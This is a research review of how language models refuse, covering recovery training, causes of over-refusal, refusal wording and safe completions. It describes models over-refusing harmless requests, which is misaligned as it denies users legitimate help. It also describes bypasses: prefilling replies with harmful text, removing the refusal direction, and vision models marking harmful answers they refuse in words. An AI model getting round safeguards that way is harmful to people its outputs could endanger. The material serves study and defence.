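The model could also act on the signal. The table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues started Gemma 2 9B's replies with 500 tokens of harmful text. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests.

| Method | Harmful replies stopped |
|---|---|
| Ordinary continuation | 0% to 1.3% |
| Markers inserted, model continues from them | 79.2% to 93.6% |
| Markers inserted, probe decides | 99.7% to 100% |

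The middle row is the most informative about the model's own behaviour. The model had continued the harmful answer, but it usually refused when the inserted markers let it start again. The signal doesn't always lead to refusal, though. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the probe worked almost perfectly, but inserting the markers was much less effective at making the model refuse.

Zhang and colleagues' signal probably isn't the same as the one Zhou and colleagues tried to measure. By the time the markers appear, the context contains a harmful answer as well as a harmful request, and the answer may be easier to recognise. This could explain why the signal becomes clearer as the reply gets longer. Testing harmful requests followed by harmless replies would help show whether the signal reflects the request or the answer.

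The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Both studies found that harm was harder to read from the latest reply token, while Zhang and colleagues found it easy to read at inserted markers. In a transformer, an activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activations at the end of the request stay the same as the reply grows. They may affect later tokens less, but the model can still retrieve the information they hold.

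Markers don't always strengthen the refusal signal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several partly aligned reasoning models, a probe detected refusal during the reasoning, but its score dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end the reasoning. The study attributes much of the drop to particular attention heads that suppress refusal. A marker's effect seems to depend on its role in training. Models usually learn to refuse at the start of the assistant's turn, but they normally begin an answer when the reasoning ends.

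### Training models to return to refusal

Qi and colleagues tried to extend refusal training with recovery examples, which contain a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They further trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also included harmless requests paired with the model's original answers to preserve its general abilities.

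After the training, the model diverged more from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers. When the researchers started replies with 5 to 40 tokens of harmful text, the original model continued harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases and the newly trained model in 3% to 5%. General quality fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older reference model dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

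Zhang and colleagues found that a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of training refused only 47% to 61% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text. That is far better than the original model's rate of about 1% or less, but it suggests that the model had not learned to recover at every depth. Lyu and colleagues also found that recovery learned at the start of a reply carried over only partly to later points. With this training, Gemma refused slightly fewer harmless XSTest questions (12.8% instead of 14.0%), but Llama 2 refused more.

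Recovery examples address shallow outputs, but they don't necessarily make refusal less dependent on one internal direction. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tackled both problems with DeepRefusal, which combines recovery examples with a change to the model's internal activity during training. They removed the refusal direction at random layers and tokens while still requiring the model to refuse harmful requests. In their main setting, they selected each layer, and then each token within a selected layer, with a probability of 0.5, so removal affected about a quarter of all layer and token combinations.

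The results for the chat version of Llama 3 8B show how distinct the two meanings of "shallow" can be. The table shows how often the model complies with harmful requests when its reply begins with harmful text and when the refusal direction is absent.

| Further training | Reply begins with harmful text | Refusal direction absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Refusal examples | 82.7% | 83.5% |
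| Refusal and recovery examples | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Random removal, no recovery examples | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Full DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Recovery examples taught the model to return to refusing after a harmful opening, but it still relied heavily on the refusal direction. With random removal, the model could refuse without that direction but rarely recovered from a harmful opening. Ordinary refusal examples did little for either problem.

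The right-hand column doesn't show how many refusal mechanisms the new model has. It may have learned several, or moved refusal to features that the usual method of finding a direction misses. Results also varied between models. After full DeepRefusal, Llama 2 7B still complied with 36.9% of harmful requests when the direction was absent. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea by training the model in rounds to refuse without the mechanisms found earlier.

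Xie and colleagues' method lowered Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, from 6.89 to 5.94. Training on refusal examples alone lowered it to 6.27, so much of the drop came from further training in general. Knowledge scores barely changed, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 72.4%.

Over-refusal rose sharply when training removed the direction more often. The model trained on refusal and recovery examples refused 20.0% of harmless test requests, compared with 28.5% for DeepRefusal in its main setting and 49.5% when training removed the direction everywhere. The direction may help the model distinguish which requests to refuse, so a model that learns to refuse without it may become less selective. But training on ordinary refusal examples left the direction in place and still led to an over-refusal rate of 39.5%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

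## Why models refuse harmless requests

Training on refusal examples makes a model refuse more harmless requests, even though every request in those examples is harmful. This is probably because most of the words in a harmful request are harmless, and training ties them to refusal along with the harmful ones. Helpful examples can undo this, but they work much better when their requests closely resemble the harmful ones. Studies disagree about whether over-refusal also has a distinct representation inside the model.

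### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues use the term refusal trigger for a harmless cue in a harmful request that training has linked to refusal. To extract these triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each request and keep the rest. For example, a request for the steps to break into an office's locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents became a request about getting into a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely. They then sent each rewritten request back to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if it declined to answer.

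GPT-4o also rewrote each trigger at three levels, each further from the original. Level 1 changes only the wording. Level 2 may drop one detail, in this case "legally". Level 3 may drop anything, and here the trigger became a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely in an office.

The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that other developers had trained to rarely refuse. The table shows the share of these harmless requests that the fine-tuned model refused. The weight on refusal examples is a, so a = 1 means the model was fine-tuned only on refusals.

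| Harmless request | Before training | a = 1 | a = 0.2, with helpful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The right-hand column is the most informative. Rewording the triggers made almost no difference, so the model wasn't matching exact phrases. Removing content from them did make a difference. The a = 1 column is less informative because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. The table has no row for harmless requests unrelated to the training data, so it's unclear how much of the 45.4% at level 3 comes from the remaining resemblance to the triggers.

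In a second experiment, the chat version of Llama 2 showed a similar pattern, but part of it was there before the training. It already refused 22.2% of the triggers and 3.2% of the level 3 requests. After training at a = 0.2, it refused 66.9% of the triggers and 31.7% of the level 3 requests.

Xue and colleagues also looked for the effect in the activations. From layer 15 onwards, they compared the last-token activations of harmless requests from Koala, a collection of chat data, with those of the triggers. The requests that Llama 2 refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were to theirs.

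This evidence is weaker than it seems because the comparison used a model that had already learned to refuse about 95% of the triggers. At those layers, two requests on unrelated subjects could have similar activations only because the model is about to refuse both. Comparing activations for the same requests in the model before fine-tuning would avoid this problem.

### How refusal spreads between requests

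In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe mathematically how refusal spreads to harmless requests. They fine-tuned base versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 on 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca and 1,000 refusal examples. As training went on, refusals of harmful and borderline requests rose together. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing ordinary requests, such as "describe how a hurricane forms", reached about 10% before training ended.

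After a small training step on request x with reply y, the log probabilities of the first reply token for another request x′ change by approximately

Δ log p(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, G is the slope of the loss with respect to the raw token scores for x, and A converts a change in raw scores into a change in log probabilities. K measures how much the scores for x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same way. When K is large, a step that makes "I'm sorry" more likely after x also makes it more likely after x′.

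Suppose a very simple model refuses a request when the score w · h is high, where h is the request's activation and w is a set of weights. K(x′, x) is then h′ · h. Let the first number in h track a suspicious subject and the second track harmful intent. Each refusal example adds its h to w, and each helpful example subtracts its h from w.

| Training examples | w | Harmful (1, 1) | Borderline (1, 0) | Ordinary (0, 0) |
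|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One refusal | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One refusal, one ordinary helpful | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One refusal, one borderline helpful | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The refusal example raises the score of the borderline request because the two share a subject. An ordinary helpful example can't correct this, since it lacks the feature that causes the problem. A helpful example of a borderline request corrects it completely, but also halves the harmful request's score. In a real model, ordinary requests share some features with harmful ones, such as the phrase "can you help me", so helpful examples of ordinary requests should correct part of the problem.

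Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 requests of each kind. K between harmful and borderline requests was high from the start of safety fine-tuning and stayed fairly stable, so they attribute over-refusal to similarities learned in pretraining.

A model can distinguish two requests and still carry a refusal over from one to the other, because activations that are easy to separate can also have a large inner product. For example, the sign of the second number perfectly separates the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), but their inner product is 99, almost as large as the 101 that each has with itself. Refusals can therefore carry over from harmful to borderline requests even though Llorente-Saguer found that base models' activations separate the two very well.

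Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why over-refusal persists even when the training data include correct answers to borderline requests. They define a model's preference for refusing a request as

m(x) = log p(refusal | x) − log p(answer | x)

A small training step on harmful requests changes a model's preference for refusing a borderline request over answering it by about η (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harmful. Here η is the learning rate, g_refuse and g_answer are the loss gradients for refusing and answering the borderline request, and g_harmful is the gradient from the refusal examples. In Llama 2 7B Chat, g_harmful was more similar to g_refuse than to g_answer, so each step on harmful requests tended to push the model towards refusing borderline ones.

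Some of this similarity must come from the replies, because g_harmful and g_refuse both train the model to produce refusals. Kim and Kim likewise found that stock refusal statements contribute to over-refusal. Measuring the same gradients on ordinary requests paired with refusals would show how much the requests contribute to the similarity.

### Helpful examples that match the harmful ones

If refusal triggers cause over-refusal, helpful examples that contain the triggers should reduce it. Xue and colleagues made 248 such examples from their harmful training requests and compared them with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. The table gives the results for Llama 3. Every row except the last shows refusals of harmless requests.

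| Test | Before training | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, general chat | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1K, database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful compliance, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

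The matched examples led to far less over-refusal, although there were only about 1% as many. Harmful compliance was higher (8.0% instead of 1.4%), which fits the simple model, where a borderline helpful example also lowers the score of the harmful request. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings over-refusal below its level before training, but in their own results, all five rates in the table ended higher than they began.

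Refusal triggers don't easily explain the mathematics result. The model trained with Alpaca refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, though these have little in common with a request to steal documents. Perhaps it learned to answer requests that resemble Alpaca's and refuse everything else. Matched examples would prevent that, because they differ from the harmful requests only in being harmless.

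The Alpaca run may also be unusually bad. Lu and colleagues used a similar amount of Alpaca data, and their Llama 3 8B refused 41% of 1,319 borderline requests from OR-Bench, rather than nearly all. The studies started from different versions of the model and used different refusal examples, but matched examples would probably still have a smaller advantage over a better baseline.

Xue and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, replacing the matched examples with their level 2 or level 3 rewrites. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% with level 2 and 60.3% with level 3, about as high as with Alpaca, while harmful compliance fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%. All three sets consist of rewritten harmful requests, so this is good evidence that close resemblance matters. The effect of level 2 is surprisingly large, given that those rewrites drop at most one detail from each request.

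Borderline examples can also help a model that already over-refuses. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline requests. The model then answered 66% of hard OR-Bench requests, up from 26%, and its safety score on JailbreakBench stayed at 96%. Training included other requests from OR-Bench, but the model also improved from 76% to 92% on OKTest, an over-refusal test whose requests did not appear in training.

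Training on borderline requests doesn't always help. When Lu and colleagues added some from XSTest to their 21,000 training examples, Llama 3 8B still answered only 59% of the OR-Bench requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 34% to 53%. The added requests made up only a little over 1% of the mixture and weren't based on the harmful requests in the training data.

### Whether over-refusal has its own directions

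Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that over-refusal and ordinary refusal look different inside the model. If over-refusal were ordinary refusal set off by the wrong cue, the two should look alike, at least by the time the reply begins. The researchers gave models harmless tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating a question about how to make chlorine gas, and counted any refusal as over-refusal, however harmful the text.

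Over-refusal depended heavily on the task. Llama 3.1 8B refused 37% of translation requests and 28% of sentiment analysis requests, but less than 2% of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle words. Maskey and colleagues report that the model could refuse a text in one task and accept it in another, so a sensitive word isn't always enough to trigger a refusal.

Each task has an over-refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmless requests it refused and on those it answered. Directions for refusing harmful requests are computed in a similar way, using harmful requests that the model refused. The table shows how much of each set of directions a single best direction captures.

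| Model | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

Maskey and colleagues conclude that one direction is enough for refusals of harmful requests, but that over-refusal varies by task and needs several. They acknowledge that the difference is large only in Llama. Noise may account for some of it, because several of Llama's over-refusal directions were estimated from fewer than 20 refused requests. Over-refused requests also lay close to answered requests for the same task, so the vectors between them were short, and noise distorts a short vector's direction more than a long one's.

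In Llama, removing the direction for refusing harmful requests reduced those refusals from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. Maskey and colleagues emphasise that the intervention stopped more correct refusals than over-refusals, but it still stopped more than half of the over-refusals, which means many of them depended on the same direction as correct refusals. An intervention tailored to each task stopped all the over-refusals, but it also lowered refusals of harmful requests to 30%.

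These results fit the pattern Pan and colleagues found for disguised harmful requests, in which different cues feed into a shared direction in later layers. Over-refusals could begin differently across tasks and then converge with other refusals. Chen and colleagues' plots of Llama 2 7B Chat also fit this pattern, with harmful and borderline requests forming visibly separate groups at layer 13 and increasingly overlapping in deeper layers. However, a two-dimensional plot can hide differences along other directions.

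### Separating the requests before refusal training

Lu and colleagues tried to stop refusal from spreading by changing the activations first. In the simple model, moving the harmful request from (1, 1) to (0, 1) would make its inner product with the borderline request zero. A refusal example would then raise the harmful request's score without changing the borderline request's score.

Lu and colleagues call their method contrastive refinement. It uses 250 borderline requests from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, but no refusals. At a middle layer, training pulls together the activations of requests of the same kind and pushes apart those of different kinds, while the later layers stay frozen. Ordinary safety fine-tuning follows. Lu and colleagues prove, under several simplifying assumptions, that making the activations less similar lowers an upper limit on K. They also measured K between harmful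 and borderline requests directly, and it fell substantially.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B, ordinary | Llama 3 8B, refined first | Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | Qwen 2.5 7B, refined first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench requests answered | 59% | 85% | 34% | 71% |
| OKTest requests answered | 89% | 92% | 87% | 94% |
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 93% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The models became much less likely to refuse harmless requests and only slightly less safe. They also lost some general ability. Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, fell from 45% to 39%, and a model judge preferred its replies to those of the ordinarily trained model only 46% of the time.

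The improvement was less consistent when Chen and colleagues retested the method on three chat models with their own data. Contrastive refinement reduced over-refusal more than plain fine-tuning in only 7 of 15 comparisons, including 1 of 5 for Llama 2 13B. These models had already learned to refuse, whereas Lu and colleagues started from base models. Refinement may work better before a model has learned to refuse, but the two studies also used different training data.

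Chen and colleagues' alternative, GOAL, combines a contrastive loss with a change to the weight updates. It finds the main directions of the gradients from refusal examples and removes them from the updates for borderline examples. In the simple model, the borderline update changes from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5), so the weights end at (0.5, 1.5). The harmful request keeps its score of 2, while the borderline score falls from 1 to 0.5. The changed update protects refusals of harmful requests but leaves some over-refusal.

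Llama 2 7B Chat originally answered 26% of the hard OR-Bench requests. It answered 66% after plain fine-tuning and 77% after GOAL was used on the same data. Most of the gain therefore came from plain fine-tuning on a mixture that included borderline examples, and GOAL added a smaller amount.

### Large gains in refusal with little over-refusal

Refusal training doesn't always cause much over-refusal. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) studied models that take images as well as text and can answer by marking a point or drawing a box on the image. These models often refused to answer a harmful question in words but complied when asked to mark the answer. For example, one model refused to say where in a room someone could inject drugs unnoticed, but drew a box around the place.

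The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B on 120 to 300 refusals, 1,400 to 2,200 harmless requests related to the harmful ones, and 1,548 ordinary marking tasks. The refusal rate for harmful marking requests rose by 76 to 90 percentage points on average, while the rate for harmless requests rose by only 2.3 to 3.5 points.

The activations also changed selectively. Shayegani and colleagues measured where marking requests fell on a scale along the refusal direction, where 0 is the average for a set of harmless text requests and 1 is the average for harmful ones. The table shows the results for models trained to refuse in plain text.

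| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReasoner-7B | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Representations of harmless requests barely moved in VisionReasoner. In Qwen, they moved almost a third as far as those of harmful requests, so the change was less selective.

Over-refusal also rose more on an unfamiliar test, MOSSBench, which consists of harmless image questions that can look suspicious. The same training raised refusals on it from 15.3% to 24.7% in Qwen and from 2.3% to 13.0% in VisionReasoner. The average was low partly because harmless test requests were similar to the training data.

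The related harmless examples prevented most of the over-refusal. When Shayegani and colleagues trained Qwen without them but kept the 1,548 ordinary marking tasks, the model refused 68% of harmless marking requests in one test and all of them in another. It also refused 91.3% of the requests in MOSSBench. The full training caused little over-refusal, but these results support the idea that ordinary helpful examples are a poor defence against refusal triggers.

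The form of the examples also mattered. When none of the safety examples called for written answers, Qwen refused 55.0% of MOSSBench questions, which do call for them. When all the safety examples called for written answers, it refused at most 3% of harmful marking requests. That run had only 20 refusals and 1,548 marking tasks that the model was supposed to complete, so it may have learned to always mark something.

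### Over-refusal in deployed models

Developers report little over-refusal in their 2026 models. Anthropic reports very low rates for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, and places Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest rates. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses unnecessarily less often, so safety and helpfulness can improve together.

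Not every refusal a user sees comes from the model itself, because developers also run separate classifiers that block requests or send them to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5, about 8% of tasks, most of them science questions, went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Another firm, Vals AI, recorded a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

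Anthropic says that the classifiers for the later Fable 5.1 mistakenly block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but will still block some as a precaution. Blocks by a separate classifier are not evidence of how refusal examples change the model, so over-refusal measured on a deployed product can overstate the effect of refusal training.

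## What the wording of a refusal teaches

Over-refusal also depends on the wording of the refusals in the training data. Kim and Kim trained models on the same harmful requests with differently worded replies. Depending on the wording, one model answered from 39% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Much of the difference comes from starting every refusal with the same phrase, which causes over-refusal even when the phrase is merely polite. Uniform wording therefore probably explains some of the over-refusal that researchers usually attribute to harmful content.

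### The same harmful requests with different replies

Kim and Kim trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each on 1,024 ordinary pairs and 256 refusal examples. A larger model first rewrote every refusal as a stock refusal sentence followed by a reason of at least two sentences. It then made variants by moving the stock sentence, deleting it or deleting the reason. Two more variants leave out the stock sentence and give a reason that either names the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, or refers to it with a vague phrase like "such an action".

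The table shows the share of requests that Llama answered. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain direct harmful requests, while XSTest and OKTest contain harmless ones that sound harmful.

| Refusals in the training data | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Sentence in the middle of the reason | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
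| Reason, then sentence | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Sentence alone | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reason alone | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason alone, action not named | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Reason alone, action named | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Deleting the stock sentence raised compliance on XSTest from 39% to 71%. Moving it to the end produced about two-thirds of that gain, even though this left the wording almost unchanged. When a reply starts with the stock sentence, the first token can already commit the model to a refusal, whereas a reply that starts with the reason has to address the request first.

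Deleting the sentence raised the other three models' scores on XSTest by 24 to 28 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B also improved, from 50% to 75%, as did Qwen 2.5 72B, from 42% to 79%. The gap persisted when Kim and Kim used up to 2,048 refusal examples. They ran most of the more detailed tests only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The models trained on reasons alone were about as safe as those trained on full refusals. The low rates of harmful compliance in the table apply only to direct requests. On four harder test sets, which include disguised requests, Llama complied with an average of 20% of requests after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on full refusals. It complied with 25% after training on the stock sentence alone, so the reasons seem to help the model refuse unfamiliar harmful requests.

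Length doesn't explain the results either. Reasons are about four times as long as stock sentences, so Kim and Kim also trained models on only the first sentence of each reason. These replies averaged 98 characters, close to the stock sentences' average of 89, and Llama still answered 74% of XSTest.

### The judge and the training requests

Some of the gap may come from how Kim and Kim scored the replies. For harmless requests, they told the judge to count any apology or disclaimer as a refusal, even if an answer followed. In one of their examples, a model is asked how to shoot a goal in football. It apologises for having no physical abilities, then gives tips. A model trained on stock sentences is presumably more likely to reply this way, so the rule may make it look less helpful than it is. Human annotators checked the judge only on replies from a model trained on reasons alone. A second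 judge, GPT-5.1, gave nearly the same rates for Llama (38% and 70%), but it followed the same protocol.

Deleting the stock sentence can also change what an example teaches. One of the training requests asks what happens if you put a fork in the microwave for five minutes. The full refusal declines to give instructions, then explains that the metal can spark and start a fire. Without its first sentence, the reply answers the question. The deletion turns a refusal example into a borderline example, and borderline examples reduce over-refusal. It is unclear how many of the 256 requests are like this one.

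### A polite opening instead of a refusal

Kim and Kim's most informative control avoids both problems. They added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of each reasons-only reply, which left the reasons unchanged and introduced no apology or disclaimer. Llama's compliance on XSTest still fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with the stock refusal sentence. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained on the thank-you replies thanked the user, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. The model trained on reasons alone explained how to use epoxy putty.

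In another control, Kim and Kim replaced the stock sentence with 15 hand-written refusals in different styles. The table shows compliance on XSTest for both controls.

| Model | Reason alone | Polite opening and reason | Varied refusal sentences and reason | Stock refusal sentence and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 44% | 55% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 55% | 63% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68% | 51% | 44% | 44% |
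| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 54% | 43% | 37% |

In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the polite opening caused at least 70% of the drop that the stock refusal sentence caused. In Qwen, it caused about 40%.

Suppose each training example adds the features of its request to the weights of the first token of its reply, and four harmful requests share a risky word but have different subjects.

| Openings of the four replies | Weight on the risky word | Weight on each trained subject | Score of a harmful request | Score of a harmless request with the risky word |
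|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| All different | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With a shared opening, the weight on the risky word builds up across all four examples, and the harmless request scores 80% as high as a harmful one. That falls to 50% when the openings differ, because each opening token is learned from only one example. The comparison considers only the highest-scoring opening, which is reasonable because Kim and Kim had their models always choose the most likely token. Real reasons also share some openings, such as "It is", so the contrast should be weaker in practice.

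But wording can have this effect without further training. Kim and Kim gave base models a prompt containing five sample exchanges, three of which were refusals. Llama answered 52% of XSTest when the refusals had a stock sentence and a reason, and 81% when they had only a reason. Since the weights did not change, the build-up in the table can't be the whole explanation. Base models may tend to copy an opening they have seen several times.

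Uniformity isn't the only cause of over-refusal, either. Varied refusal sentences led to less over-refusal than the stock sentence in Llama and Mistral, but made no difference in Gemma. In Gemma and Qwen, they led to more over-refusal than the fixed polite opening, so in those models the meaning of the sentence seems to matter more than its repetition. The test doesn't remove repetition completely, because each of the 15 phrasings still appears about 17 times across the 256 examples. With varied refusals, Mistral's compliance with direct harmful requests also rose from at most 1% to about 10%.

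### Tying refusal to a single word

To see whether the stock sentence links refusal to particular words, Kim and Kim chose harmful requests containing "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". They trained five versions of each model on the same requests and reasons. In each version, only the replies to requests containing one chosen word, about 51 replies, began with a refusal sentence. They tested each version on 50 harmless questions per word. The table shows Llama's compliance.

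| Word in the harmless question | No refusal sentences | Sentence tied to this word | Sentence tied to another word (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 66% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 89% |

For most words, compliance fell only when the refusal sentence was linked to that word. "Money" was an exception, because compliance fell in every version and only a small part of the drop was specific to the word. The individual figures are noisy (the drop for "kill" amounts to three questions), but in all four models, compliance for each of the five words was lowest, or tied for lowest, in the version that linked the refusal sentence to that word.

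All five versions were trained on the same harmful requests containing the word "shoot", and all learned to respond with a reason instead of instructions. Therefore, only the refusal sentence can explain why the word became a stronger refusal trigger in one version. This adds to Xue and colleagues' account of refusal triggers. A harmless word in a harmful request becomes a stronger trigger when the reply has a stock opening that the model can associate with the word.

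The same problem affects experiments that compare refusal and helpful examples without controlling the wording, such as Jain and colleagues' toy experiment, which used a single null token.

However, Kim and Kim's results don't show how much over-refusal would remain if wording had no effect. After training on reasons alone, Llama still failed to answer 29% of XSTest by the strict standard. Those failures could come from the harmful requests, from the cautious tone of the reasons, or from training a base model on only 1,024 ordinary examples. Training a model on the ordinary examples alone would help separate these causes.

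### Evidence from the first token

Kim and Kim also measured the entropy of the first token, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one token and higher when it spreads the probability over several.

| Requests | Llama, sentence and reason | Llama, reason alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (AdvBench) | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding (XSTest) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary (AlpacaEval) | 0.62 | 0.76 |

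An entropy of 1.11 is about what three equally likely tokens would give, while 0.04 means the model is almost certain. The result for harmful requests is unsurprising, because Kim and Kim trained one model to open all its refusals in nearly the same way. The XSTest result is more interesting, because the near-certainty partly carries over to harmless requests.

They then tested which words in a request affect the first token. They replaced one token at a time with a blank, measured the change in entropy, and sorted the influential words by hand. For the model trained with stock sentences, the influential words were risky ones in 48 of 79 XSTest questions, words with little content in 24, and words that carried the question's meaning in 7. For the model trained on reasons alone, they carried the meaning in 78 of the 79.

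Kim and Kim infer that stock sentences make a model rely on superficial cues. The keyword experiment supports this, but the word test is only indirect evidence about how a model represents a request, because the first token has a different role in each model. After training with stock sentences, the first token largely determines whether the model refuses. A model trained on reasons alone often begins with a sentence about the subject, such as "Blowing up a balloon", so words about the subject affect its first token. Two models could therefore represent a request in the same way and still give different results on this test.

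Kim and Kim also tried to reduce over-refusal further with a published method that removes a single direction from the activations. In the models trained on reasons alone, they found no candidate direction that met the method's limit on side effects. These models may not concentrate over-refusal in one direction, but the method's developers designed it for instruction-tuned models, and Kim and Kim don't report whether it worked on their models trained with stock sentences.

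A better test would compare the harmfulness and refusal directions in the two kinds of model. If wording changes only the link between harm and the reply, both kinds should have similar harmfulness directions at the end of the request but different refusal directions at the end of the prompt.

### Safe completions

OpenAI moved away from stock refusals in 2025 for a different reason. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that refusal training makes a model judge the intent behind a request, when it should judge whether its own reply is safe. In their example, o3, an OpenAI model trained with refusals, supplied detailed figures for igniting pyrotechnic material when the request read like an engineering exercise, but gave a stock refusal to a blunter request for the same information.

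Their alternative, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, is called safe completion. The model first learns from examples that consult a written safety policy and then choose one of three kinds of reply. It can answer in full, give only general information that is safe to share, or decline with a brief reason and suggest alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply according to

r = h · s

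where h is the reply's helpfulness and s is its safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply can earn a high h indirectly, for example by offering useful alternatives. The values below are invented.

| Reply to a harmful request | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
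| Full answer with a serious violation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A reward based only on whether the model refused would score the first two replies equally. Safe-completion training favours the second, which has to suit the particular request, so the model is less likely to learn one stock reply. The third row shows a possible weakness, since a reply with a minor violation can earn slightly more than a safe refusal if it is helpful enough.

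Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two models' replies to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. The reviewers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those models differ in many ways besides safety training.

| Measure | Controlled pair, refusal training | Controlled pair, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
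|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also cut by a third the share of replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. Automated graders found that helpfulness improved most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a reply with concrete alternatives 3. The human comparisons are better evidence that people find the replies more useful.

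Safety did not improve in every category. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures are probably less serious, and unsafe replies from safe-completion models were generally less severe. Both fit a reward that penalizes minor violations less than major ones.

Yuan and colleagues' results are consistent with Kim and Kim's but don't confirm them, because safe-completion training changes the reward and the range of acceptable replies as well as the wording. The study also measured only the models' outputs, so it is unclear whether a model trained this way still has a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found, or whether it represents harmful requests differently.

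Safe completions did not end overcautious replies. In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded preachy. It reported that GPT-5.3 Instant made far fewer unnecessary refusals and toned down the moralising introductions. If such introductions are common in the training data, they could also act as stock openings.

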